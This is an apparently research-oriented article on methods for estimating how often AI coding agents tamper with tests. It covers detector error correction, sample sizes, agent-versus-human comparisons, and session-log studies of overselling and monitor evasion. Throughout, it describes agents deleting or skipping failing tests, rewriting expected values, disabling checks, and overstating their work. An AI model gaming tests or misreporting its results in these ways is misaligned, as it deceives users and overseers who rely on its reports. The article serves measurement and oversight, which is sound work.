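Excluding rejected pull requests can bias the opportunity rate in either direction. Suppose agents left a test failing in 250 of the 1,250 opportunities and maintainers rejected all 250. If the maintainers noticed none of the tampering, the merged sample would contain 100 cases in 1,000 opportunities, and the rate would rise from 8% to 10%. If they also rejected half of the tampered pull requests, the merged sample would contain 50 cases in 950 opportunities, and the rate would fall to 5.3%.

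Public repositories leave out work that never left the developer's machine. A developer who sees an agent delete a test may discard the session. Rates based on commits and pull requests therefore include only tampering that the developer missed or accepted, and finding the rest requires session logs.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even when it is fairly accurate. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent changes that it leaves alone. Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity searches the 10,000 pull requests:

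| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No tampering | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 3.77% of the pull requests, nearly four times the true rate, and only 21% of the flagged ones are real cases.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Let *t* be the true rate, *g* the share that the detector flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. Flagged changes are either real cases that the detector caught or innocent changes that it flagged by mistake:

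$$g = Se \cdot t + (1 - Sp)(1 - t)$$

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives

$$g = t\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for *t* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$t = \frac{g + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this recovers the true rate:

$$t = \frac{0.0377 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.0077}{0.77} = 0.01$$

The correction works only if the researcher knows the specificity very accurately. Here is what happens to the estimate when the researcher assumes slightly wrong values:

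| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | −0.3% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 98% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 97% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 97% | 0.9% |

An error of ten points in sensitivity changes the estimate little, but an error of one point in specificity more than doubles it or makes it negative. This is because 99% of the changes involve no tampering. In 10,000 changes, one point of specificity amounts to 99 false alarms, about as many as the 100 real cases.

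A negative estimate is a useful warning that the assumed specificity may be too low. At 96% specificity, false alarms alone would make up about 4% of the sample, but the detector flagged only 3.77%. Unless the gap is due to chance, the detector's specificity on this sample must be higher than 96%. It is common practice to replace a negative estimate with zero, which could make a bad assumption look like evidence that agents never tamper with tests.

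A specificity measured on one set of pull requests can be wrong for another. Suppose 60% of pull requests change tests, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those and none of the rest. Its specificity is 95% among pull requests that change tests and 97% among all pull requests. Combining the 95% figure with the flagged share of all pull requests could give a negative rate. Sensitivity measured on a benchmark may also not apply to real projects, where cheating can be subtler. If the detector makes more mistakes for one agent than for another, the researcher has to estimate the error rates and correct the results separately for each agent.

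### Why unflagged changes need labels too

Reading the 377 flagged pull requests to remove false alarms leaves 80 confirmed cases, or 0.8% of all 10,000. This is a lower limit because the detector may have missed cases in the other 9,623 pull requests, and the flagged ones give no information about whether it missed 20 or 200.

The researcher therefore needs to label a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose readers find four cases among 2,000. Scaling up to all 9,623 gives about 19 missed cases, for an estimated rate of

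$$\frac{80 + 9{,}623 \times \frac{4}{2{,}000}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.99\%$$

With only four cases, the 95% interval for the number of missed cases is wide, from about 5 to 49. The rate could therefore be from about 0.85% to 1.3%, before allowing for similarities within repositories.

The readers read every flagged pull request but only about a fifth of the others, so the cases they found among the others have to be scaled up before calculating the detector's sensitivity. They found 80 cases among the flagged pull requests and four among the others. Scaling the four up to 19 gives a sensitivity of about 81%. This step is easy to forget, and skipping it would give 95%.

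This direct calculation needs far fewer labels than measuring the specificity and putting it into the Rogan-Gladen formula. Labelling about 4,500 innocent changes would measure a specificity of 97% to within half a percentage point, but that uncertainty alone would leave the corrected rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Edwards and colleagues give an example with the same weakness. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity came from only 32 people without the virus.

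The Rogan-Gladen formula is still useful when a large sample has too many flagged changes for people to read them all, but the method for calculating the interval matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on about a million simulated datasets. The traditional 95% intervals contained the true rate much less than 95% of the time, and several treated the detector's error rates as known exactly. A Bayesian method and a newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel performed as intended. The Bayesian method also can't produce a negative rate. But Flor and colleagues drew the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so very few of their datasets had a rate as low as that of tampering. A researcher should repeat the simulation with rates near 1% before relying on either method.

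### How many changes a study needs

For a true rate *t* and a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation for the sample size at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, t(1 - t)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,100 independent changes. Estimating it to within 0.25 points takes about 3,100, which may be enough to learn whether tampering is common.

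Pull requests from the same project aren't independent, because they share tests, maintainers and instructions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical tests wrongly assume independent runs, whereas Milanese and colleagues use models that allow for differences between repositories. For planning, researchers summarise the problem as a design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups increases the required sample:

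$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)r$$

Here *m* is the number of pull requests per repository and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With 20 pull requests per repository and *r* at about 0.105, the design effect is 3 and the study needs about 57,300 pull requests, more than AIDev's curated subset contains. The invented dataset has roughly the same design effect, since its 100 cases come from only 30 repositories. If the cases were spread at random, about 90 repositories would have at least one.

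Milanese and colleagues' sample has about 47 agent-supported pull requests per repository. With the same *r*, its design effect would be nearly 6. Adding repositories is therefore more useful than adding pull requests from repositories already in the sample.

These figures assume that the researcher can recognise every case. With a detector that has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the researcher would need about 212,000 independent changes to estimate the rate with the same margin of 0.1 percentage points after applying the Rogan-Gladen correction, even if the detector's error rates were known exactly.

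Having readers check some of the pull requests reduces the number needed. With 40,000 independent pull requests, the detector would flag about 1,350. Reading all of those and a random 6,000 of the others would give roughly the same margin. If nearly all the missed cases were in pull requests that changed an existing test, and those made up a fifth of the total, readers would need to read only about 1,250 of them instead of the 6,000. A smaller sample of the rest would show whether tampering also occurs elsewhere, for example in settings files. Clustering would increase all of these numbers.

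### A study protocol

1. Choose the main rate and write down the analysis before seeing any results. The rate per agent-supported pull request is the best main measure for public data, with the opportunity rate as a secondary one. *VeeReview* (2026), a comparison of 1,454 agent pull requests with matched human ones, specified its main outcome in advance. One of its four comparisons had shown an effect in an earlier analysis but not in the final model, which is a good reason to fix the method as well as the outcome.

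2. Define the population and period. Draw repositories at random from those that meet a minimum level of activity, and take a limited number of pull requests from each. Don't select projects by popularity alone. Use a small pilot to estimate the design effect, then set the sample size.

3. Identify agent-supported pull requests from several kinds of trace. Record which trace matched, the agent, the date and, where possible, the model.

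4. Collect merged, rejected and open pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) gives a simple rule based on GitHub's timestamps: a pull request with a merge time is merged, one with only a closing time is closed unmerged, and any other is open. Save the original commits, review comments and continuous integration logs at once, before GitHub or the project deletes them.

5. Reconstruct the versions before and after each pull request, for merged and unmerged work alike. Also compare the first submitted version with the final one, to find edits that reviewers repaired.

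6. Develop the detector on other repositories and then freeze it. It should cover deleted tests, new skip markers, loosened or conflicting assertions, and settings that exclude tests.

7. Divide the pull requests into three groups: flagged, unflagged with changes to existing tests or test settings, and all others. Read every flagged one, or a random sample if there are too many, and a random sample from each of the other two groups. Record how many each group contains.

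8. Mix the selected pull requests together and hide the detector's verdict as well as any sign of an agent. Have two people label each one separately, and run the old tests on the new code wherever the project builds.

9. Calculate the rate by scaling the cases in each group up to the size of that group. If some repositories had a higher chance of selection than others, weight for that too.

10. Calculate the interval by drawing whole repositories at random, with replacement, and repeating the full calculation each time. This keeps pull requests from the same project together. With very few cases, use a Bayesian model that includes differences between repositories.

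11. Estimate the opportunity rate where continuous integration logs show that an existing test failed. Count one opportunity per pull request, and count only tampering that followed a recorded failure. Report how many pull requests had no usable log.

12. Repeat the calculation under other reasonable choices. Count the cases that the readers could not decide first as innocent and then as tampering, leave out the repository with the most cases, and compare merged work with all submitted work. Give separate results for each agent that has enough data.

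13. Publish the numerator and denominator for every rate, along with the code, the reading instructions and the labels. Another researcher can then convert a rate per pull request into a rate per changed test without repeating the study.

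## Comparing agents with human developers

A 1% tampering rate for agents is hard to interpret without a rate for human developers, who also weaken tests. In Kim and colleagues' study of disabled tests, 27% of the cases involved an unfixed bug or a failure that developers had decided to leave alone. If people also tamper in 1% of their pull requests, handing work to agents doesn't raise the rate, although a project may still collect more weakened tests if agents let it merge more work. If people tamper in only 0.1%, the agents' rate is ten times the human rate. The comparison should count unjustified weakening in both groups, whether or not anyone authorised it.

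No published study seems to compare how often agents and people tamper with tests. Several studies compare how the two groups write and change tests, and the largest includes a rough measure of test weakening.

### What can distort the comparison

Agents and people do different work under different conditions. Researchers can correct for some of the differences, but others leave little or no public record:

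| Difference | In the public record? | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Yes | Compare agents and people within each project |
| Size of the change | Yes | Compare changes of equal size |
| Language | Yes | Analyse each language separately |
| Date | Yes | Compare the same months |
| Type of task | Partly, in titles and labels | Match on type, though difficulty stays hidden |
| Review | Partly, in comments and commits | Include rejected work and first submissions |
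| Model version | Rarely | Use the date as a rough substitute |
| User's instructions | Almost never | Nothing, without session logs |

Differences between projects can be large enough to reverse a result. Suppose agents do most of their work in a careful project and people do most of theirs in a careless one:

| Project | Agent pull requests with tampering | Human pull requests with tampering |
|---|---|---|
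| Careful | 16 of 4,000 (0.4%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Careless | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 40 of 4,000 (1%) |
| Both | 36 of 5,000 (0.72%) | 42 of 5,000 (0.84%) |

Agents could tamper twice as often as people in every project and still have a lower combined rate, if they worked mostly in projects where tampering is rare. Real projects differ greatly in how much they use agents. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) examined commits that added tests to ten TypeScript projects. Agents had written 1.9% of these commits in one project and all of them in another.

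Larger pull requests are more likely to change test code. In the Java data of Milanese and colleagues, the predicted share of human pull requests that do so rises from 20.9% at 10 lines to 85.3% at 1,000. Agent-supported pull requests in that dataset were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines compared with 52 for human ones, but *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports almost equal medians of 90 lines for agents and 88 for people. Comparing pull requests of equal size adjusts for such differences, but it leaves out any extra tampering that comes with agents writing more code for the same job. If an agent writes 93 lines for a job that a person would do in 52, the comparison matches that job with a bigger human one.

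The type of task matters because many tasks never involve a test. Haque and colleagues found that Codex touched test files in 55% of its pull requests for new features but only 8% of those for documentation. The mix of tasks also differs between agents. Features made up 55% of Claude Code's pull requests and 33% of Copilot's, while Copilot did more bug fixes. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that acceptance also varies with task type. Projects accepted 84.0% of agents' routine chores but only 55.4% of their performance improvements, a bigger gap than the one between agents on most types of task. Task type doesn't measure difficulty, though, and benchmarks suggest that difficulty has a strong effect on cheating.

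Programming language affects how often an agent encounters a failing test. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java but only 27.0% in Python. A mistake in a Python change is therefore less likely to make an existing test fail, so the agent has less reason to tamper with one.

Agents' behavior also changes quickly. Haque and colleagues found that the share of agent pull requests that touched tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Codex's share rose from 31% to 58% between May and July, while Devin's stayed near a third. Comparing agent and human pull requests from the same months avoids mistaking such changes for the effect of using an agent, but it can't separate the effects of two models in use at the same time.

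Instructions are the hardest factor to account for. One user may tell an agent to add tests for everything it changes and leave the old ones alone, while another asks it to get the build passing by any means. The same model would produce different commit histories for the two users, and a researcher could not tell why from either history. Instruction files in the repository contain only the standing rules, not the user's request for each task.

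Review can remove tampering before a merge, so it matters whether people review agents' work as closely as each other's. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared the two in the same repositories:

| Reviewers | Agent pull requests (9,616) | Human pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
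| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People were much less likely to be the only reviewers of an agent's pull request. But at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones (the sum of the last two rows). The reviewers' comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human ones. Even the remaining comments don't prove close reading, because Duma and colleagues put "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism.

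### What earlier studies measured

Most earlier studies measured how often agents change tests, what their tests look like, or how much code those tests run. They did not measure tampering, and a pull request can do well on all three measures while weakening an existing test.

In an April 2026 study, Milanese and colleagues found that 42.9% of agent-supported pull requests in their AIDev sample changed test files, compared with 40.0% of human ones. They then read a sample of the pull requests that changed test files. The table shows what happened to tests when a pull request also changed the code. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the agents' odds divided by the human odds.

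| Change to tests | Agent-supported (339) | Human (294) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 232 (68.4%) | 161 (54.8%) | 1.79 |
| Modified | 70 (20.6%) | 128 (43.5%) | 0.34 |
| Deleted | 3 (0.9%) | 14 (4.8%) | 0.18 |

Agents seem to add tests and leave existing ones unchanged. But the result for deletions comes from only 17 pull requests, and the study combined all its projects without adjusting for differences between them.

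That study's figure for ignored tests in agent-supported pull requests is almost certainly a copying error. Among pull requests that touched tests, the paper gives a mean of 1.607 added ignored tests for agent-supported ones and 0.153 for human ones. But the agents' mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation are identical to those for another problem, unexplained numbers in tests. The paper also doesn't list ignored tests among the problems that differed between the groups, so the figure is not evidence that agents skip more tests.

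Yoshimoto and colleagues found that agents' tests had a median of two assertions, compared with one in people's tests, though their lengths were similar, at 12 and 11 lines. They counted a test as an agent's only if an agent had written every line in the latest release. A test that an agent wrote and a person later corrected therefore counted as human, which probably makes the agents' tests look better than they were when new. In one project, people had since changed or removed all of the agents' tests.

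Results for test coverage, which doesn't show what a test checks, are mixed. Yoshimoto and colleagues could run the tests in only three of their ten projects. Agents' commits raised branch coverage more than people's did in one of these (0.183 percentage points against 0.008) and less in another (0.006 against 0.213). Dipongkor and colleagues, who had no human group, found that agents' test changes raised the coverage of the agents' own code by 15.6 points in Java and 9.6 in Python, but coverage rose in only a minority of the pull requests.

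### A comparison within 391 repositories

The Java study that Milanese and colleagues published in October 2026 is much larger. It covers 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 were agent-supported and the other 95,759 were classed as human, though some may include agent work that left no trace. Each repository had at least ten of each kind. Most of the projects are small and young, with a median of three stars, three contributors and an age of 1.3 years, which makes them very different from the popular projects that many AIDev studies use. Nearly all the agent work came from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code.

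With all the repositories combined, the two groups look the same: 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of human ones changed test code. To compare them within repositories, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets some of its numbers vary from one repository to another. If *p* is the chance that a pull request in repository *j* changes test code, the model is

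$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\alpha + a_j) + (\beta + b_j) \times \text{agent} + \gamma \times \log(\text{size})$$

The variable "agent" is 1 for an agent-supported pull request and 0 for a human one. The terms do the following:

- *α* is the average starting level, and *a<sub>j</sub>* raises or lowers it for repository *j*. A project that rarely changes its tests has a low starting level for agents and people alike.
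- *β* is the average difference between agents and people, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how far repository *j* departs from that average.
- *γ* adjusts for the size of the change.

The model assumes that *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* follow bell curves. This pulls estimates based on little data towards the average, so a repository with only ten agent pull requests does not get an extreme estimate.

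Raising *e* to the power *β* gives the odds ratio in a typical repository, where *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are zero. For changing test code, it is 1.65, with a 95% interval from 1.46 to 1.88. For a change of 50 lines, the model predicts that 43.8% of human pull requests and 56.4% of agent-supported ones change tests. These percentages correspond to odds of 0.78 and 1.29, whose ratio is 1.65. In this example, agent-supported pull requests change tests about 29% more often, not 65% more often as the odds ratio might suggest.

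Combining the repositories hid this difference because agents did more of their work in projects that change tests less often. In the raw counts, agents changed tests more often than people in 272 of the 391 repositories and less often in 114. The difference also varies widely between repositories. The model estimates that 95% of them have an odds ratio between 0.24 and 11.33, so the average is of little use for predicting the difference in any particular project.

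The study then separates adding, modifying and deleting tests. The table gives odds ratios for three situations, along with the predicted share of pull requests that delete a test:

| Situation | Add | Modify | Delete | Human pull requests that delete | Agent-supported pull requests that delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request changes only tests | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| Test calls code that the pull request changed | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 4.6% | 3.7% |
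| Other tests in a pull request that changes code | 1.58 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 7.2% | 4.6% |

Agents add tests more often than human developers do, and modify and delete them less often, in all three situations. The gap in deletions is smallest for tests that call the changed code. The code change often forces those deletions, whereas tidying up old tests is optional. In pull requests that change both code and tests, the gap stays below two percentage points for changes of up to 100 lines, but for unrelated tests it reaches five points at 1,000 lines (14.2% for people and 9.2% for agents).

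The tests that agents added looked much like the ones people added in the same project. Milanese and colleagues compared nine features, such as the number of assertions and the use of mocks, and detected a difference in only one. Among the added tests, 6.4% of those by agents and 10.6% of those by people had no explicit check. Part of this gap may arise because people more often put checks in helper methods, where the study doesn't count them.

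All these results describe agents and developers working together. A developer chose each task, may have edited the agent's work, and in many cases decided whether to merge it. The statistical models adjust for the repository and the size of the change, but not for the type of task, its difficulty or the date.

### Modified tests that lost every check

The study's closest measure of test weakening is how often an edit removed every explicit check from an existing test. An explicit check is an assertion in the test's own body, a call that verifies how the code used a mock, or a declaration that the test expects an error.

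| | Agent-supported | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Modified tests examined | 57,858 | 336,752 |
| Tests that lost every explicit check | 458 | 1,658 |
| Share | 0.79% | 0.49% |
| Model's prediction for a typical repository | Below 0.01% | 0.16% |

The raw share is 1.6 times as high for agents as for people. But the model gives an odds ratio of 0.008 for a typical repository, which would mean that agents hardly ever remove all of a test's checks. Both can be true if a few projects account for most of the agents' cases. Suppose agents and people each modify 1,000 tests in each of ten projects. In nine of the projects, agents strip all the checks from one test and people strip them from four. In the tenth, agents strip them from 71 tests and people again from four. Agents then have fewer cases than people in the typical project but twice as many in total, 80 compared with 40.

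The real data seem even more uneven than this. The differences between repositories have a standard deviation of 6.29 on the model's logarithmic scale, so a shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds ratio by about 540. The corresponding factor for whether a pull request changes tests at all is about 2.7. Because the spread is so wide, agents do worse than people in an estimated 22% of repositories, even though they do much better on average.

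The 22% is an estimate from the fitted curve, not a count of repositories where agents clearly did worse. In seven repositories, the 95% interval for the odds ratio lies entirely above 1, which suggests that agents stripped checks more often there. No repository has an interval entirely below 1, but that is weak evidence against agents, because stripping is so rare that one can hardly tell from a single repository whether agents do it less often than humans. Agents modified about 148 of the examined tests per repository. If they stripped checks at the overall human rate of 0.49%, and the cases were independent, a repository with that many modified tests would have no cases nearly half the time.

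Milanese and colleagues leave open whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. This seems right, and not only because the two figures conflict. The cases are so concentrated in a few pull requests that the researchers could not estimate how much pull requests in the same repository differ. They left that variation out of the model, which probably makes its intervals too narrow.

They also didn't read the 2,116 cases, some of which may only have moved checks into helper methods. Even a real loss of checks might have a good reason. The measure also misses most of the edits that tampering could involve, including changed expected values, looser assertions, skip markers and deleted tests.

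The study also measured changes to assertions, which include some of those edits. In the model for edits of equal size, agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and people did so in 13.9%. Changing an expected value from 180 to 190 counts as a rewrite, so this comparison would probably have revealed a very large excess of such edits by agents but might have missed a small one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.8 percentage points below people to 1.9 points above, so agents could falsify an extra 1% of the tests they modify without producing a detectable difference.

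### Why agents delete fewer tests

The lower deletion rate is weak evidence that agents are more careful with tests than people are, because few deletions have anything to do with hiding a failure. For unrelated tests in pull requests that also change code, the predicted rates are 72 deletions per 1,000 human pull requests and 46 per 1,000 agent-supported ones. If two of the 72 and four of the 46 were made to hide a failure, agents would tamper twice as often as people despite deleting fewer tests.

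Agents may simply tend not to delete code of any kind. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' solutions to real bugs with developers' fixes. On the 197 tasks that all five solved, the models kept between 28.3% and 34.8% of the code that the developers had deleted. They usually found the right file but often kept the old line. In 29.0% of all passing solutions, the model kept the old logic and added a condition to bypass it.

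This habit could reduce test deletions. If an agent keeps an old function behind a condition instead of removing it, the function's tests still run and pass, so the agent doesn't need to delete them. The habit would also explain why the gap is widest for optional clean-up. But the comparison with developers' fixes covered only code outside the tests, and keeping a line that a developer deleted isn't always a mistake.

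Ebrahimi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 200 tasks that require only deletion, 53 of which involve test files. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79% correct. Ten of the twelve models failed mostly by deleting too little, but GPT-5.6 Sol more often deleted too much. Adding deletion examples to the training of a small model reduced its share of incomplete deletions from 80.4% to 66.5%. The low rate of test deletion by agents may therefore rise as training changes.

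Evidence from public repositories is less consistent. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found that merged human pull requests delete more lines than merged agent ones, with a medium effect size (a Cliff's delta of 0.45). Robbes and colleagues found the reverse for single commits, with a median of seven deleted lines for AI-assisted commits and five for human ones. Both findings can be true, because people tend to split a pull request into more commits than agents do. Agents sometimes delete tests too. In a small group of Java pull requests where the agents' test changes had not improved coverage, Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 added. This group probably exaggerates the imbalance, because pull requests that add useful tests would usually improve coverage and so be excluded.

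Developers may also handle tasks that involve deleting tests themselves rather than give them to agents. Removing an old feature or reorganising a test suite requires knowing what the project still needs, while a new feature with new tests is easier to delegate. Milanese and colleagues consider this plausible but could not test it, because their models don't adjust for the type of task. Adjusting for the size of the change doesn't solve this, because a 500-line clean-up is far more likely to delete tests than a 500-line feature.

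The study includes only merged pull requests, so agents' lower rate of deleting unrelated tests could also be due to maintainers rejecting those deletions. Suppose agents proposed to delete unrelated tests as often as people do, in 7.2% of pull requests. To bring the merged share down to 4.6%, maintainers would have to merge those pull requests only about 62% as often as agents' other pull requests.

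Such heavy filtering seems unlikely. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged agent pull requests from popular projects. In 79.1% of them, they saw no revisions in response to feedback and no commits by a reviewer. The same was true of 165 of the 167 Codex pull requests. They also read 353 rejected pull requests and attributed only 35.7% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent, although another third had no visible reason. The smaller projects in the Java study probably review even less, since they merged agent-supported pull requests after a median of 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for human ones. Developers may still have thrown out some bad deletions before opening a pull request.

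Reluctance to delete and a different mix of tasks therefore seem the most likely explanations for the agents' low deletion rate, and neither implies that agents are less willing to hide a failure. A better comparison would run both groups' deleted tests on the new code, as Pinto and colleagues did for human deletions. If a larger share of the agents' deleted tests fail, agents could be deleting tests to hide failures even though they delete few.

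## What session logs show that commits do not

Running a deleted test on the new code can show that the deletion hid a failure, but not whether the agent saw that failure or whether the user had asked it to delete the test. A session log can often show both, because it records the user's messages, the agent's replies, and the tool calls and their output from one agent run.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add gift cards to a shop's checkout and to leave existing prices alone. The agent's new code breaks the discount function, and the agent then edits a test to match. The two records would contain the following:

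| Event | In the session log | In the commit |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request to leave existing prices alone | Full text | Nothing |
| A test run in which `test_checkout` expects 180 and gets 190 | Full output | Nothing |
| A skip marker that the agent adds and then removes | Two edits | Nothing |
| The change of the expected value from 180 to 190 | One edit | One changed line |
| The agent's reason, that the old value was "outdated" | In its reply | Only if the agent repeats it in the commit message |

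From the commit alone, the new value could be a routine update. The log shows that the user wanted existing prices to stay the same, that the test failed after the agent's own edit, and that the agent first tried skipping the test.

The log also records failed test runs, which give the agent an opportunity to tamper and are usually missing from public data. Logs should contain many such runs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 of their steps.

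### SWE-chat

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, describe a large public collection of session logs from developers working on real projects. These developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records agent sessions, and had chosen to publish the records in their repositories. When the developer or the agent makes a commit, Entire saves the conversation and tool calls behind it as a "checkpoint". It also adds the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message, in the format that Entire's *Checkpoints* page gives:

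```text
Fix percentage discount

Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7
```

A researcher can therefore go from a suspicious commit to the conversation that produced it. Baumann and colleagues find new repositories with GitHub searches and keep adding to the dataset, which tripled in size within five months:

| | April 2026 release | September 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,851 | Almost 18,000 |
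| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Share of sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |

The logs make it easier to tell who made a change, because Entire records which committed lines came from the agent. In 25.0% of sessions, a person wrote all of the committed code and the agent only helped in other ways, such as explaining code or running Git commands. In 41.1%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code.

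SWE-chat is not a random sample of agent use. The developers in it are early adopters of a new tool who agreed to make their sessions public, and it contains no private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and filtering can raise that share. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduced the first release to 716 Claude Code sessions in which the agent had written all the code, and calculated that a random sample of 100 would include about 31 from Entire's repository. It instead took sessions from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, which gave 100 sessions from 41 repositories.

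SWE-chat also lacks some of the most relevant sessions. If a developer discards everything the agent produced, there is no commit and the log never reaches the dataset. The dataset can include a bad test edit that someone fixed before committing, but not one that led the developer to discard the whole session.

### Undone edits and stated reasons

Baumann and colleagues recover edits that never reached a commit by replaying the agent's edits in order on the files from the previous commit, marking each line as the agent's or as already there. This is especially useful for deleted tests, since a deleted test leaves no line in the commit to attribute. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used a similar method on benchmark runs, and 96.7% of the replays ended with exactly the files the agent had submitted.

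Replays of real sessions are probably less accurate, because a developer may edit a file while the agent is working on it. An agent can also delete a test file with a shell command instead of its editing tool, so researchers should search the shell commands too. The effort seems worthwhile, since only 59.4% of the code agents produced in SWE-chat survived into commits. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the rest involved weakened tests.

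An agent's account of its work is much less complete than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their tool calls in the first release of SWE-chat. The messages referred to only about one action in eleven. Because agents leave out most of what they do, failing to mention a test edit is weak evidence of concealment. The evidence is much stronger when an agent skips a failing test and then reports that all tests pass.

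Reasoning text can reveal more, but most logs don't have it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found it in only 11.5% of sessions, and its median length was 40 characters. By September the dataset included reasoning from more than 6,600 sessions, over a third of the total.

### Transluce's study

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, comes closest to measuring test tampering in real use. It covers about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study measured "overselling", in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

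Transluce wrote a detailed rubric for each of the two behaviors with help from a language model, tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading the results. Claude Opus 5 then judged every session, calling a case severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. For each case it called severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument that the behavior was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

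| Source of sessions | Sessions judged for weakened checks | Any weakening | Severe weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Severe overselling appeared in another 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, though the two groups may overlap.

None of these figures is a rate of test tampering. The category of weakened checks includes skipped tests, loosened assertions and failing tests that the agent deleted or edited, but also missed code reviews and other conduct unrelated to tests. Some of the test-related conduct also falls outside the definition of tampering. An agent that runs only part of the test suite before committing checks its work less thoroughly but doesn't weaken the suite. In another session, an agent turned off type checking in the test files to avoid fixing the errors. This wouldn't count either, because the tests kept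 the same assertions.

Transluce doesn't report how many cases involved tests. The 1.9% covers only severe cases, so it can't serve as an upper limit on test tampering. If an agent skips a test on a side branch and says so, for example, the rubric would normally count the case as present but not severe. The 14.7% is a better rough upper limit for tampering that the judge could recognise, but the true figure for tests could be far lower. Transluce has published its raw data, so someone could settle much of this by reading the roughly 730 SWE-chat sessions behind the 14.7% and recording what the agent weakened in each.

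*The Verification Horizon* reports test tampering as a separate category, based on an automated review of agents' logs. The rate was 3.69%, compared with 30.00% for code fitted to the visible tests. But the logs come from training tasks, where no user was present and the researchers had already closed off some ways to cheat, so the figure is weak evidence of how often deployed agents tamper with tests.

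### Repair, gaming and permission

Transluce's rubric allows an agent to correct a faulty test if the fix "preserves the test's discriminating power", which roughly means that the suite still rejects the same wrong programs. For example, if a test fails because its sample data lacks a field that the program requires, the agent can repair the test by adding the field, but deleting the failed assertion would be gaming.

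The rule is less helpful when an agent changes an expected value from 180 to 190, because the judge has to know the intended price. The user's request often makes this clear, as in the gift card example, but sometimes nothing in the log does.

The rubric is stricter about skipping flaky tests than the definition of test tampering is. Under the rubric, an agent may repair a flaky test, for example by removing a wrong assumption about the order of results. But skipping the test without permission counts as weakening, even if the failures were false alarms. Under the definition, proof that the test was unreliable could justify the skip. Some of the sessions in Transluce's wider 14.7% may therefore involve edits that a maintainer would consider reasonable.

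To give permission, the user must either name the shortcut or clearly understand what they are approving. "Skip that test for now" is enough, and so is a plain "yes" if the agent has just explained that the test is failing and asked whether to skip it. "Just get it done" isn't enough, and neither is permission the user gave in a different situation. An instruction in the project's files counts as permission only if it is clear. Telling the user afterwards doesn't make an unauthorised edit acceptable.

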